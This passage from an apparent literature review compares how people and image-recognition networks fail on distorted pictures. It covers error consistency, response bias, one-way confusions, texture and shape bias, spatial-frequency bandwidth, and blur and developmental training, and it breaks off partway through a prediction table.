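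Rusak and colleagues point to the strength of the training noise, describing the 2018 noise as vastly stronger than theirs. That is true of its highest levels, given the reduced contrast of the pictures, but its average strength was close to their 0.5, and Jang and colleagues succeeded with 0.67. The strength of the *test* noise is a more plausible explanation. The 2018 results come from tests at a relative strength of about 0.7 for both noises, while Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C stops at 0.38, so partial protection is more likely to improve the ImageNet-C score. This may explain much of the contrast with Rusak and colleagues. It is less convincing for Jang and colleagues, who used the 2018 recipe for salt-and-pepper noise, although their gain may have been largest at mild levels.

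Similarity between training and test distortions explains most of the other results: the smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar, the lack of transfer between white and correlated noise, and an experiment by Yin and colleagues that resembles the 2018 series C. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks on all corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. These networks did better than a standard one on 12 of 13 corruptions. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%. The networks tested on impulse noise had trained on two other kinds of noise, shot and speckle, whereas those in series C had trained on only one.

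Similarity doesn't obviously explain why training on Gaussian noise prepared networks for salt-and-pepper noise but training on uniform noise did not. Strong Gaussian noise and the two highest levels of uniform noise in the 2018 experiments both turn many pixels black or white, which gives a network some practice with salt-and-pepper dots. Gaussian and uniform noise may still differ in their distance from salt-and-pepper noise as Mintun and colleagues measure it, but they didn't test this pair.

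The remaining difference is where training started. The 2018 networks began with random weights, while the later ones had already learned to distinguish 1,000 categories in clean photographs and may have needed only to adjust features that were useful in any kind of noise. Rusak and colleagues also tried training from random weights and got worse results, but they don't report whether transfer to impulse noise specifically suffered. None of these studies fine-tuned a pretrained network on the 2018 uniform noise, which would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the noise type.

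In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on the work of Jang and colleagues, Thompson (2021) considers two kinds of noise too few to settle how networks generalize. She expects that people also have built-in tendencies, missing from current networks, that help them with unfamiliar distortions. The transfer results are compatible with this view. Even the broadest training method tested on ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix with DeepAugment, left an error rate of 48.3%. On inverse sparkles, one of the ten distortions, it lowered the error rate only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

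## Do people and networks make the same mistakes on distorted images?

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures, or give different wrong answers to the same ones. The noise-trained network of Jang and colleagues, for example, captured only part of what makes a picture hard for people. Networks that match or beat people on average may therefore still recognize objects differently, and their mistakes provide evidence of whether they do.

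### Answers that collapse onto a few categories

An observer has a response bias if they give some answers more often than the pictures warrant. The 16 categories were equally common in the 2018 experiments, so an unbiased observer would use each of them about equally often. Geirhos and colleagues measured bias by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that name category i. Entropy is 4 bits if all 16 answers are equally common, 1 bit if an observer alternates between two, and 0 if the answer is always the same.

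As the images became more distorted, the entropy of people's answers stayed close to 4 bits, while that of the standard networks fell because they increasingly gave the same few answers, such as "bottle" under strong uniform noise. In the 2017 noise experiment, 92% of AlexNet's answers were "bottle", so their entropy was 0.7 bits or less. Geirhos and colleagues calculated the entropy for each person before averaging, so the even spread of the human answers doesn't come from pooling people with opposite biases.

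The distortion itself seems to push a network toward a particular category, since the most common answer varied with the distortion. A network that can't recognize the object might instead default to the category it met most often in training. That would be "dog", because ImageNet includes many breeds. This might explain some of the answers under phase noise, but it can't explain why other answers were "bottle".

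Entropy is a limited measure of human-like behaviour, since someone who guesses at random also scores 4 bits. The specialist networks of 2018 had nearly the same entropy as people on the distortion each was trained on, but they may not have failed on the same pictures.

### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared observers picture by picture. Its measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each answer was right or wrong. Two observers agree on a picture if both name it correctly or both get it wrong, even if one mistook a cat for a dog and the other mistook it for a truck.

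Some agreement is inevitable. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their successes are unrelated, they agree on a share

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the pictures. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement. A value of 0 is what unrelated observers would get, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures. Negative values mean that one tends to succeed where the other fails. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors use to measure agreement between raters.

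Suppose that two observers each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly and agree on 76.

| | Unrelated observers | These observers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 12 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 12 |
| Agreement | 68 | 76 |

Error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The observers share twice as many failures as expected by chance, but each still fails on 12 pictures that the other recognizes.

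Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency using a model in which the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some pictures and responds independently on the others. If both are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of copied results. In the example, copying on 25 pictures gives 25 agreements, and independent responses agree on 68% of the other 75, or 51, for a total of 76.

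### Networks resemble one another more than they resemble people

The 2020 study reused ten people's earlier classifications of line drawings, silhouettes and "cue-conflict" pictures, which have the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Sixteen standard networks and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain, classified the same pictures. The table gives the average error consistency on the 1,280 cue-conflict pictures.

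| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

With this many pictures, two unrelated observers can reach an agreement of about 0.05 by chance, so the agreement between networks and people was barely above chance. It was also close to zero for line drawings. In all three experiments, networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest value, 0.793, came from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which are wired differently and have 121 and 18 layers. All the networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which may have shaped their errors more than their design did.

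The errors of newer and more accurate networks were no closer to people's on line drawings or cue-conflict pictures. They were closer on silhouettes, where ImageNet accuracy accounted for a quarter of the variation in error consistency. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, had the best score at the time on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. But its errors were almost the same as those of an ordinary ResNet-50, so feedback connections alone evidently don't make a network's errors like people's.

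Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. Similar errors would be weaker evidence of a shared strategy, because they are necessary for one but don't prove it. The human-human agreement of 0.331 is a more realistic target for networks than 1, because people differ from each other, lose concentration and sometimes guess.

### Differences in accuracy limit the score

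Error consistency corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on accuracy. If one observer is right on 75% of the pictures and the other on 44%, they must disagree on at least 31%, which caps their error consistency however similar their strategies are. The next table gives this cap for the 2017 experiment with uniform noise of width 0.1, where people were right 75.1% of the time.

| Network | Accuracy | Highest possible error consistency with people |
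|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 44.0% | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 34.0% | 0.29 |
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 0.15 |

AlexNet fails to recognize most of the objects here, and the gap between its accuracy and people's limits how much they can agree. We would therefore learn little from a low agreement score about how AlexNet recognizes objects. Two equally accurate people don't have this limit on their agreement. Klein and colleagues point out that this difference alone would make agreement between people higher than agreement between people and networks in many published comparisons.

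They extend the copying model to unequal accuracies. If a network copies people's results with probability p_copy, and people have accuracy p, then

κ = p_copy · 2p(1 − p) / (1 − c_exp).

For example, if people are right 90% of the time and the network 75%, the factor after p_copy is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, so a network that copies half of the human results scores only 0.3. The factor is exactly 1 when people are right half of the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures of that difficulty when comparing networks with different accuracies. Even then, a very accurate network can't score high, because it gets many pictures right that people miss.

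If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, error consistency is 0, regardless of which images the other gets wrong. If neither makes any errors, it is undefined. Undistorted photographs are therefore a poor test, as are pictures that nobody can recognize.

### How certain are the scores?

Most earlier studies reported error consistency as a single number. Klein and colleagues add a confidence interval, which they calculate by bootstrapping. They randomly draw as many pictures from the data as the experiment used, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

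These intervals are wide, even with 400 pictures. In simulations with that many pictures and a true value of 0.5, the interval spanned about 0.2, roughly the difference between human-human and human-network agreement in the 2021 benchmark. With few pictures and accuracy close to 0 or 100%, the estimates were also too low on average, because some random samples contained no errors or only errors. Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. For most distortion levels, the Tübingen protocol provides only 160 trials per observer.

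Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 benchmark and confirmed its main finding that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people. The ranking of the 52 networks was less certain. Each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, although the overall order was fairly stable, with about 94% of pairs staying in the same order from one resampling to the next. On Brain-Score, any of the top ten networks could have been second. Small differences between individual networks on this measure are best ignored.

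### One scale of difficulty for all distortions

Error consistency depends on accuracy, so comparing its values for mild blur and strong noise can be misleading. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put all distortions on one scale, based on how much each condition (one level of one distortion type) lowers human accuracy. They used data from the 2021 repeat of the Tübingen experiments, with four people per condition.

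They first convert each person's accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out the differences near 0 and 100%. A condition's score is then

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the logits without distortion. The 28 accuracies on undistorted pictures (four people in each of seven experiments) had a mean logit of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so it is easy to work out some points on the scale:

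| Human accuracy | Logit | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (undistorted) | 2.14 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | −3.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

On this scale, eidolons with full coherence and a reach of 8, high-pass filtering with σ = 1 and low-pass filtering with σ = 5 are about equally hard, though they look nothing alike. The scale adds no information beyond human accuracy, since the mean and standard deviation for undistorted pictures are fixed. It lets researchers compare distortions measured in different units (pixels, degrees, percentages).

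People were above chance in 54 of the 65 distorted conditions. The other 11 were 1% contrast, the strongest blur, the strongest uniform noise, the two strongest high-pass filters and six of the stronger eidolon levels. People did somewhat better than guessing even when the phases were completely randomized. Xu and colleagues grouped the conditions by fitting overlapping bell curves to the scores, and four groups fitted best: nearly undistorted, mild, strong, and so extreme that people could only guess. They left the extreme group out of the comparison with networks. The "strong" group is the least clearly defined, probably because few conditions fall in that range.

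### When people agree with each other

Xu and colleagues used misclassification agreement in addition to error consistency. It measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer to the images they both get wrong and, like error consistency, is corrected for chance.

At 5% contrast, people agreed closely on which pictures they could recognize, but not on what they mistook the others for. With mild Eidolon II distortions, they agreed less on which pictures were hard, but when two people failed on the same picture, they often named the same wrong object. Smearing an object's outline can apparently make it look like another specific object, whereas very low contrast just makes it hard to see.

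Under mild distortion, error consistency between people was similar for all distortion types, though some of this similarity may be accidental because people make few errors in these conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that these errors come mostly from pictures that were difficult to begin with. Both kinds of agreement declined under strong distortion, where errors depended more on the individual observer. Across all conditions, the pattern of people's wrong answers was more closely related to how hard the pictures were than to the type of distortion.

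### Which networks fail most like people?

The study compared 31 networks in three groups. Convolutional networks, such as VGG and ResNet, apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them at every stage. Vision-language networks, such as CLIP, learn to match pictures with their captions. Xu and colleagues averaged the two agreement measures, and divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement between people in the same condition.

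Under mild distortion, the vision transformers made less human-like errors than the vision-language and convolutional networks, even though the transformers were often the most accurate. Under strong distortion, the errors of the vision transformers and vision-language networks were about equally human-like, and more so than those of the convolutional networks. The paper's introduction swaps the convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and results agree with the order given here.

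Overall, no network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Under mild distortion, however, several networks often gave the same wrong answers as people, and in this respect they approached human-human agreement.

The convolutional networks' fall in the ranking may partly reflect their accuracy. Xu and colleagues chose conditions that were equally difficult for people, but the networks' accuracies still varied. Under strong blur and uniform noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was almost zero. For uniform noise, the gap in accuracy could explain much of this, because it limits how high error consistency can be. In the 2018 tests at a width of 0.35, a ResNet-50 without noise training scored 6.2% and people scored 45.6%, which limits error consistency to 0.15. But under blur at σ = 7, the same network scored 18.9% and people scored 48.5%,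 which would allow a value of up to 0.40. So for the convolutional networks that failed under blur, the images they got wrong were probably unrelated to the ones people got wrong.

It is also hard to say why the groups differed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its training. The convolutional networks had all trained on the standard ImageNet photographs, while the vision-language networks had learned from far larger collections, with captions instead of category labels. The transformer group included EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.

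### One-way confusions

Mistakes can also be more common in one direction than the other. An observer may often take cats for dogs but rarely take dogs for cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for such confusions in the 2018 data. Let C(i, j) be the share of pictures of category i that an observer calls j. A pair of categories is asymmetric if C(i, j) and C(j, i) differ at all. If an observer calls 20% of cats dogs and 5% of dogs cats, the difference for that pair is 0.15. Breadth is the share of the 120 possible pairs that are asymmetric, and strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs.

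People mistook one category for the other more often than the reverse in about 85 of the 120 category pairs (a breadth of 0.712), compared with about 64 pairs for networks (0.535). But this asymmetry was over three times as strong in networks, with a strength of 0.141 compared with 0.042 for people.

This fits the response bias reported in 2018, since a network that answers "bottle" to everything mistakes cats for bottles but never the reverse. The networks didn't have one fixed fallback category, though. Their surplus errors went to about five categories on average (six for people), and the category that received the most wrong answers was the same in only 21% to 46% of conditions, depending on the network, compared with 73% for people.

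Breadth should be interpreted with some caution because it counts every difference, however small, and more trials reveal more differences. The human figure pools several people. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled data to one observer's number of trials, breadth fell to 0.33, about the same as for individual observers. The pooled figure therefore describes a group of people better than any one person. Caglar and colleagues also report strengths of 0.024 to 0.043 for individual observers. These values are puzzling because most conditions had only ten pictures per category and observer, so an individual's nonzero differences should rarely be smaller than 0.1.

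How concentrated the errors are in one wrong category is a better-controlled comparison. Compared with a random pattern containing the same number of errors, the most common wrong category received an extra 28% of the errors in networks and an extra 9% in people.

Another comparison tested 15 newer networks, including vision transformers and CLIP. All six network families had lower breadth than people (0.45 to 0.72, against 0.92) and higher strength (0.050 to 0.090, against 0.022). Seven of the networks rank among the most human-like on error consistency, yet their breadth averaged only 0.50. The size of these differences is uncertain because the human data contained four times as many trials per category, which inflates human breadth and lowers strength.

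Caglar and colleagues also asked whether one-way confusions affect how gracefully performance declines as an observer retains less information about the picture. They used rate-distortion theory, where "distortion" means the penalty for errors, not a change to the image. In the real data, most of the links they found disappeared once they controlled for accuracy. Their evidence for an effect independent of accuracy comes mainly from simulations, in which weak, widespread confusions preserved more information than strong, concentrated ones at the same accuracy.

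### Does training on distortions make mistakes more human?

The 2018 data included ResNet-50s trained on distorted images. The overall index in the table divides the one-way part of the errors by the size of all errors, so it depends less on the number of errors. The breadth in the last row follows from the averages for the other groups.

| | Accuracy | Breadth | Strength | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
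| People | 56% | 0.71 | 0.042 | 1.04 |
| Standard networks | 50–52% | 0.45–0.46 | 0.12–0.15 | 1.32–1.34 |
| Specialist networks | 79% | 0.50 | 0.030 | 1.02 |
| Networks trained on mixtures | 78% | 0.58 | 0.025 | 1.01 |
| Larger group of distortion-trained networks | 48% | 0.55 | 0.12–0.15 | 1.21 |

The specialists and the networks trained on mixtures matched people on the overall index, but their one-way confusions were even weaker than people's and covered fewer pairs. Caglar and colleagues conclude that training on distortions removed the strong confusions but did not spread the remaining ones across as many pairs as in people.

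Differences in accuracy may explain part of this result. These two groups made only about half as many errors as people, so they had fewer confusions of any kind, which tends to lower both breadth and strength. A fairer test would strengthen the distortions for the networks until they made as many errors as people.

Their high accuracy also suggests that these networks were mostly tested on distortions they had trained on. The larger group did about as badly as the standard networks, as one would expect if many of its tests used unfamiliar distortions. Its one-way confusions also remained strong. The most common wrong category accounted for 38% of its errors, compared with 41% to 45% for the standard networks and 18% for people.

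## Do networks fail because they rely on texture and fine detail?

If a network recognizes a cat mainly by its fur, it will fail when noise or blur hides the fur, while a person who relies on the cat's outline may still recognize it. Such a difference could explain both the gaps in accuracy and the different mistakes. Researchers have looked for differences in the use of texture (the repeated pattern of a surface, such as fur or bark) and spatial frequency (how coarse or fine the useful patterns are). The two overlap but are not the same, because a sharp outline is fine detail but not texture.

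### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the role of texture with cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made them by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Ten people and four standard networks chose among the usual 16 categories. The measure of interest is shape preference,

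shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which ignores answers that name neither object. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the experimenters asked another ten people to go by texture, these people still often chose the shape.

To test whether this preference matters under distortion, the researchers used training to change it. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserves outlines but makes texture a poor clue to the label. To check that texture had become less useful, they tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones, even when it had been trained on repainted images. ResNet-50, which has no such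 restriction, scored 92.9% and 79.0%.

Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 22% to 81%. The network also became more accurate than a standard one under uniform noise, phase noise, reduced contrast, high-pass filtering and eidolon distortions, although it had not trained on any of these. It often reached human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that people are robust because they rely on shape, which distortions damage less than texture.

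Low-pass filtering was the exception. The repainted pictures made the network worse at recognizing blurred objects. The researchers suggest that the network came to rely on sharp edges because paintings contain a lot of fine detail. Results on ImageNet-C show the same weakness. The table gives error rates relative to AlexNet's (lower is better).

| Test pictures | Standard ResNet-50 | Trained on repainted pictures | Trained on repainted and ordinary pictures |
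|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three kinds) | 81.3 | 72.2 | 67.0 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
| All fifteen corruptions | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |

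Training only on repainted pictures did not improve overall performance on distorted images, partly because the network was less accurate even on clean photographs (60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network). Training on both repainted pictures and ordinary photographs improved performance on 13 of the 15 corruptions and made it slightly worse on zoom blur and brightness. Further training on ordinary photographs then undid about 60% of the overall gain.

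The texture explanation doesn't obviously predict this pattern. Half of the mixed training set was ordinary photographs, where texture is a useful clue, yet training on the mixture gave better results than training on pictures that made texture useless.

### Shape preference or more varied training?

Repainting makes texture uninformative, but it also makes the training pictures far more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects. They converted photographs from 20 ImageNet categories into edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings without texture. They also repainted the edge maps, and in one version blended the repainted edge maps half and half with the original photographs.

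They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each kind of picture, then continued training it on a mixture of those pictures and ordinary photographs. All the networks named about 87% of clean photographs correctly, so differences in general accuracy can't explain the results. The table shows the counts of their answers to 100 cue-conflict pictures and the shape preference calculated from those counts with the formula above.

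| Pictures added to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape preference | Accuracy on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

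Adding edge maps more than tripled shape preference but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. Adding blended pictures gave the highest accuracy with the weakest shape preference of any added set. Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts edge maps ahead of repainted photographs. The formula reverses that order, but on either measure the results for edge maps and blended pictures contradict the supposed link between shape preference and robustness. Tests with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, and with 200 categories, gave similar results.

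The researchers conclude that networks become robust by training on varied pictures that still resemble photographs, and that their preference for shape is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

This is strong evidence against using shape preference as a measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence about people, who may use shape differently from a network trained on line drawings even though both would count as preferring shape on cue-conflict pictures. The network may depend on thin edges, which blur erases and noise imitates, while people may not depend on any single edge.

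In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues kept nearly all the weights of a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scale and shift that its normalization layers apply to each feature. Retraining on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and retraining on speckle noise raised accuracy on that noise from 61.3% to 82.7%. Retraining on repainted pictures doubled the number of shape answers. The network had apparently already learned features that survive distortion, but they had little influence on its answers. These gains don't demonstrate transfer, because the network was retrained and tested on the same type of picture each time.

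### Taking away one cue at a time

A cue-conflict picture also may not show which cue an observer needs in an ordinary photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The textures also contain pieces of shape, such as the outlines of small bottles. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape.

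The researchers instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into 9 squares and shuffling them, and smaller shapes by using 36. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 ms and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

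| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 with modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling the 36 squares of an image leaves most of its surface texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. But the standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the shapes of an object's parts. A modern training procedure more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained, so the network's design doesn't fix this reliance.

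The table doesn't fully rule out texture as a cause, since smoothing it reduced the standard network's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%. The researchers also found that the filter left roughly half of the texture. A more basic problem is that shuffling and smoothing are themselves unfamiliar distortions. Shuffled squares have false edges along their borders, for example, and a network may fail because of these edges rather than because it has lost a cue it needs.

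### Noise in one frequency band

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked which spatial frequencies matter for recognition. They adapted critical band masking, a method Harvey Fletcher developed to study hearing. The method adds noise to one range of frequencies at a time. An observer is sensitive to a range if weak noise there ruins recognition, and can ignore that range if even strong noise does no harm.

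The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20%. They then added noise in one of seven frequency bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image (the number of light-dark stripes that fit across the picture). Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. The noise had four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16. Fourteen people, recruited online, chose among the 16 categories without a time limit, and 76 networks classified the same pictures.

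For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven thresholds and took its width at half its height,

bandwidth = 2s·√(ln 4),

where s is the standard deviation of the curve in octaves. People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. The networks ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98. In other words, the frequencies that matter span a factor of 2 in people and of about 5 to 63 in networks. The centres of the lowest and highest bands were only six octaves apart, so the widest networks were sensitive to noise at practically every frequency tested.

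This difference in bandwidth could explain why white noise harms networks so much more than people. People were most sensitive to noise between about 28 and 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that band contains only about 15% of the power of white noise (π(56² − 28²)/224² ≈ 0.15). If people can ignore the rest, the noise that affects them is much weaker than the noise that affects a network. But the explanation is partly circular, because the bandwidth was itself measured by testing how noise affects recognition.

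Blur shows that people can use coarser patterns when the frequencies in the human band are removed. In the 2018 experiments, people still named 48.5% of pictures correctly after low-pass filtering with σ = 7 pixels, which reduces a pattern of 28 cycles per image to less than a ten-thousandth of its strength, and finer patterns even further. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to a band and filtering it out give different results in people.

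Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape preference. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. However, networks can become more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a network, without having narrower bands. In a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in how much they had trained against such attacks, more training made the networks more robust but also widened their bands. The researchers did not measure robustness to ordinary distortions such as fog, or test whether narrowing a network's band would improve it.

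### Training on blur

People constantly see blurred objects, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and the eye focuses at one distance at a time. ImageNet photographs are mostly sharp. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, proposed that this makes networks depend too much on fine detail. They trained eight network designs, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, on greyscale ImageNet pictures with three mixtures of blur:

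- only sharp pictures;
- a weak mix, with 69.4% sharp pictures and mostly slight blur in the rest;
- a strong mix, with equal shares of sharp pictures and pictures blurred with σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

The weak mix is based on eye-tracking recordings of people doing everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. The strong mix roughly imitates the loss of sharpness toward the edge of the visual field.

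Training on blur significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions (the standard 15 plus 4 extra). With the strong mix, networks recognized objects much better under every kind of blur and pixel noise, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic stretching. The strong mix did not help with fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast, saturation or spatter. Since fog and contrast mainly alter coarse patterns, this split fits the frequency-based explanation that Yin and colleagues proposed for noise training.

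The blur-trained networks improved on impulse noise even though they started from random weights, as did the 2018 networks that failed to transfer between noises. A random start therefore doesn't by itself prevent transfer to an unfamiliar noise. Milder test noise and more varied training photographs may have helped the blur-trained networks.

Jang and Tong tested the networks' units with striped patterns and found that blur training made the units respond most strongly to coarser stripes, as expected. In most networks, it also made units respond to a wider range of spatial frequencies, especially in the middle layers. This result doesn't support the idea that robust networks need narrower tuning, although the tuning of individual units is a different measurement from a whole network's sensitivity to noise.

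The strong mix raised shape preference to over 60%. As with repainting, shape preference and robustness increased together, without evidence that one caused the other. On the 17 tests of the 2021 benchmark, blur-trained networks were also more accurate, and their errors were more consistent with people's.

Blur-trained networks also matched brain activity better than standard networks did, though mainly in early visual areas. For ten people viewing sharp, low-pass and high-pass filtered objects, the blur-trained networks' similarity patterns were closer to those of the early areas for sharp and high-pass pictures but not for low-pass ones. Early visual areas responded much alike to different high-pass objects, whereas standard networks distinguished them very well. Blur training improved the match by making the networks' responses to these objects harder to tell apart. In monkeys viewing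 sharp pictures, the strong mix improved predictions for neurons in the early areas V1 and V2 but made little difference for V4 or the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage important for recognizing objects.

### Training that imitates infancy

Newborns have blurry vision, are insensitive to low contrast and see little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated all three limitations and relaxed them during training, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the training pictures represented two months of life.

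To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, the software splits a picture into wave patterns, deletes those weaker than a threshold, and reassembles the rest. The threshold falls with simulated age. Lu and colleagues argue that strong coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones look more like texture.

This training raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings, on a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. The 70% version was slightly more accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%), while the 83% version lost about four points. The 83% version was more robust than the ordinary network to all 16 distortions tested. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate under pixelation and other losses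 of image quality.

Contrast mattered more than blur. The next table shows the shape preference that resulted from developing only some of the abilities.

| What developed during training | Shape preference |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Sharpness | 41% |
| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast development also contributed most to robustness. Developing sharpness or colour alone helped with some blurs and JPEG compression but hardly at all with noise or weather. Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks, however, handled noise well. The difference may be due to when training included blurred pictures. Jang and Tong kept them in until the end, and report that in earlier work, networks trained on gradually sharper pictures soon lost the ability to recognize blurred ones.

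Lu and colleagues also shuffled the developmental stages, so the network received the same range of pictures in random order. This lowered its shape preference, which suggests that the order has an effect beyond the variety of the pictures. They don't report the same comparison for robustness, so the variety of the pictures could still account for much of the gain under distortion.

The study gives another reason to distrust the cue-conflict score. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures gets a high value on that score, but it recognized only 14.3% of abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 8.7%, and the most shape-oriented developmental version recognized 36.2%.

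### What the explanations predict

Each explanation implies a pattern of gaps between people and standard networks. These predictions follow from what each distortion removes from the image, and the researchers didn't publish them in advance.

If networks rely on texture, people should do much better than networks when noise or blur hides texture but leaves outlines visible. High-pass filtering preserves fine texture, so the gap should be small. Phase noise breaks up outlines but keeps each picture's balance of coarse and fine patterns, which is part of its texture, so networks should do about as well as people.

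The hypothesis that networks rely on fine detail makes the same predictions for noise and filtering. It makes no clear prediction for phase noise, which disturbs coarse and fine patterns equally.

If people use a narrow band of spatial frequencies and networks use a wide one, white noise should harm networks more than people. High-pass filtering should too, because it removes coarse patterns that only the networks need. Phase noise scrambles all frequencies, including the ones people use, so people should have little advantage. Strong low-pass filtering removes the band people use but leaves some coarse patterns for networks, so networks should do better than people.

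| Distortion | Observed human advantage | Networks rely on texture | Networks rely on fine detail | Networks use a wider band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Large | Large (correct) | Large (correct) | Large (correct) |
| Low-pass filtering | Large | Large (correct) | Large (correct) | Networks ahead (wrong) |
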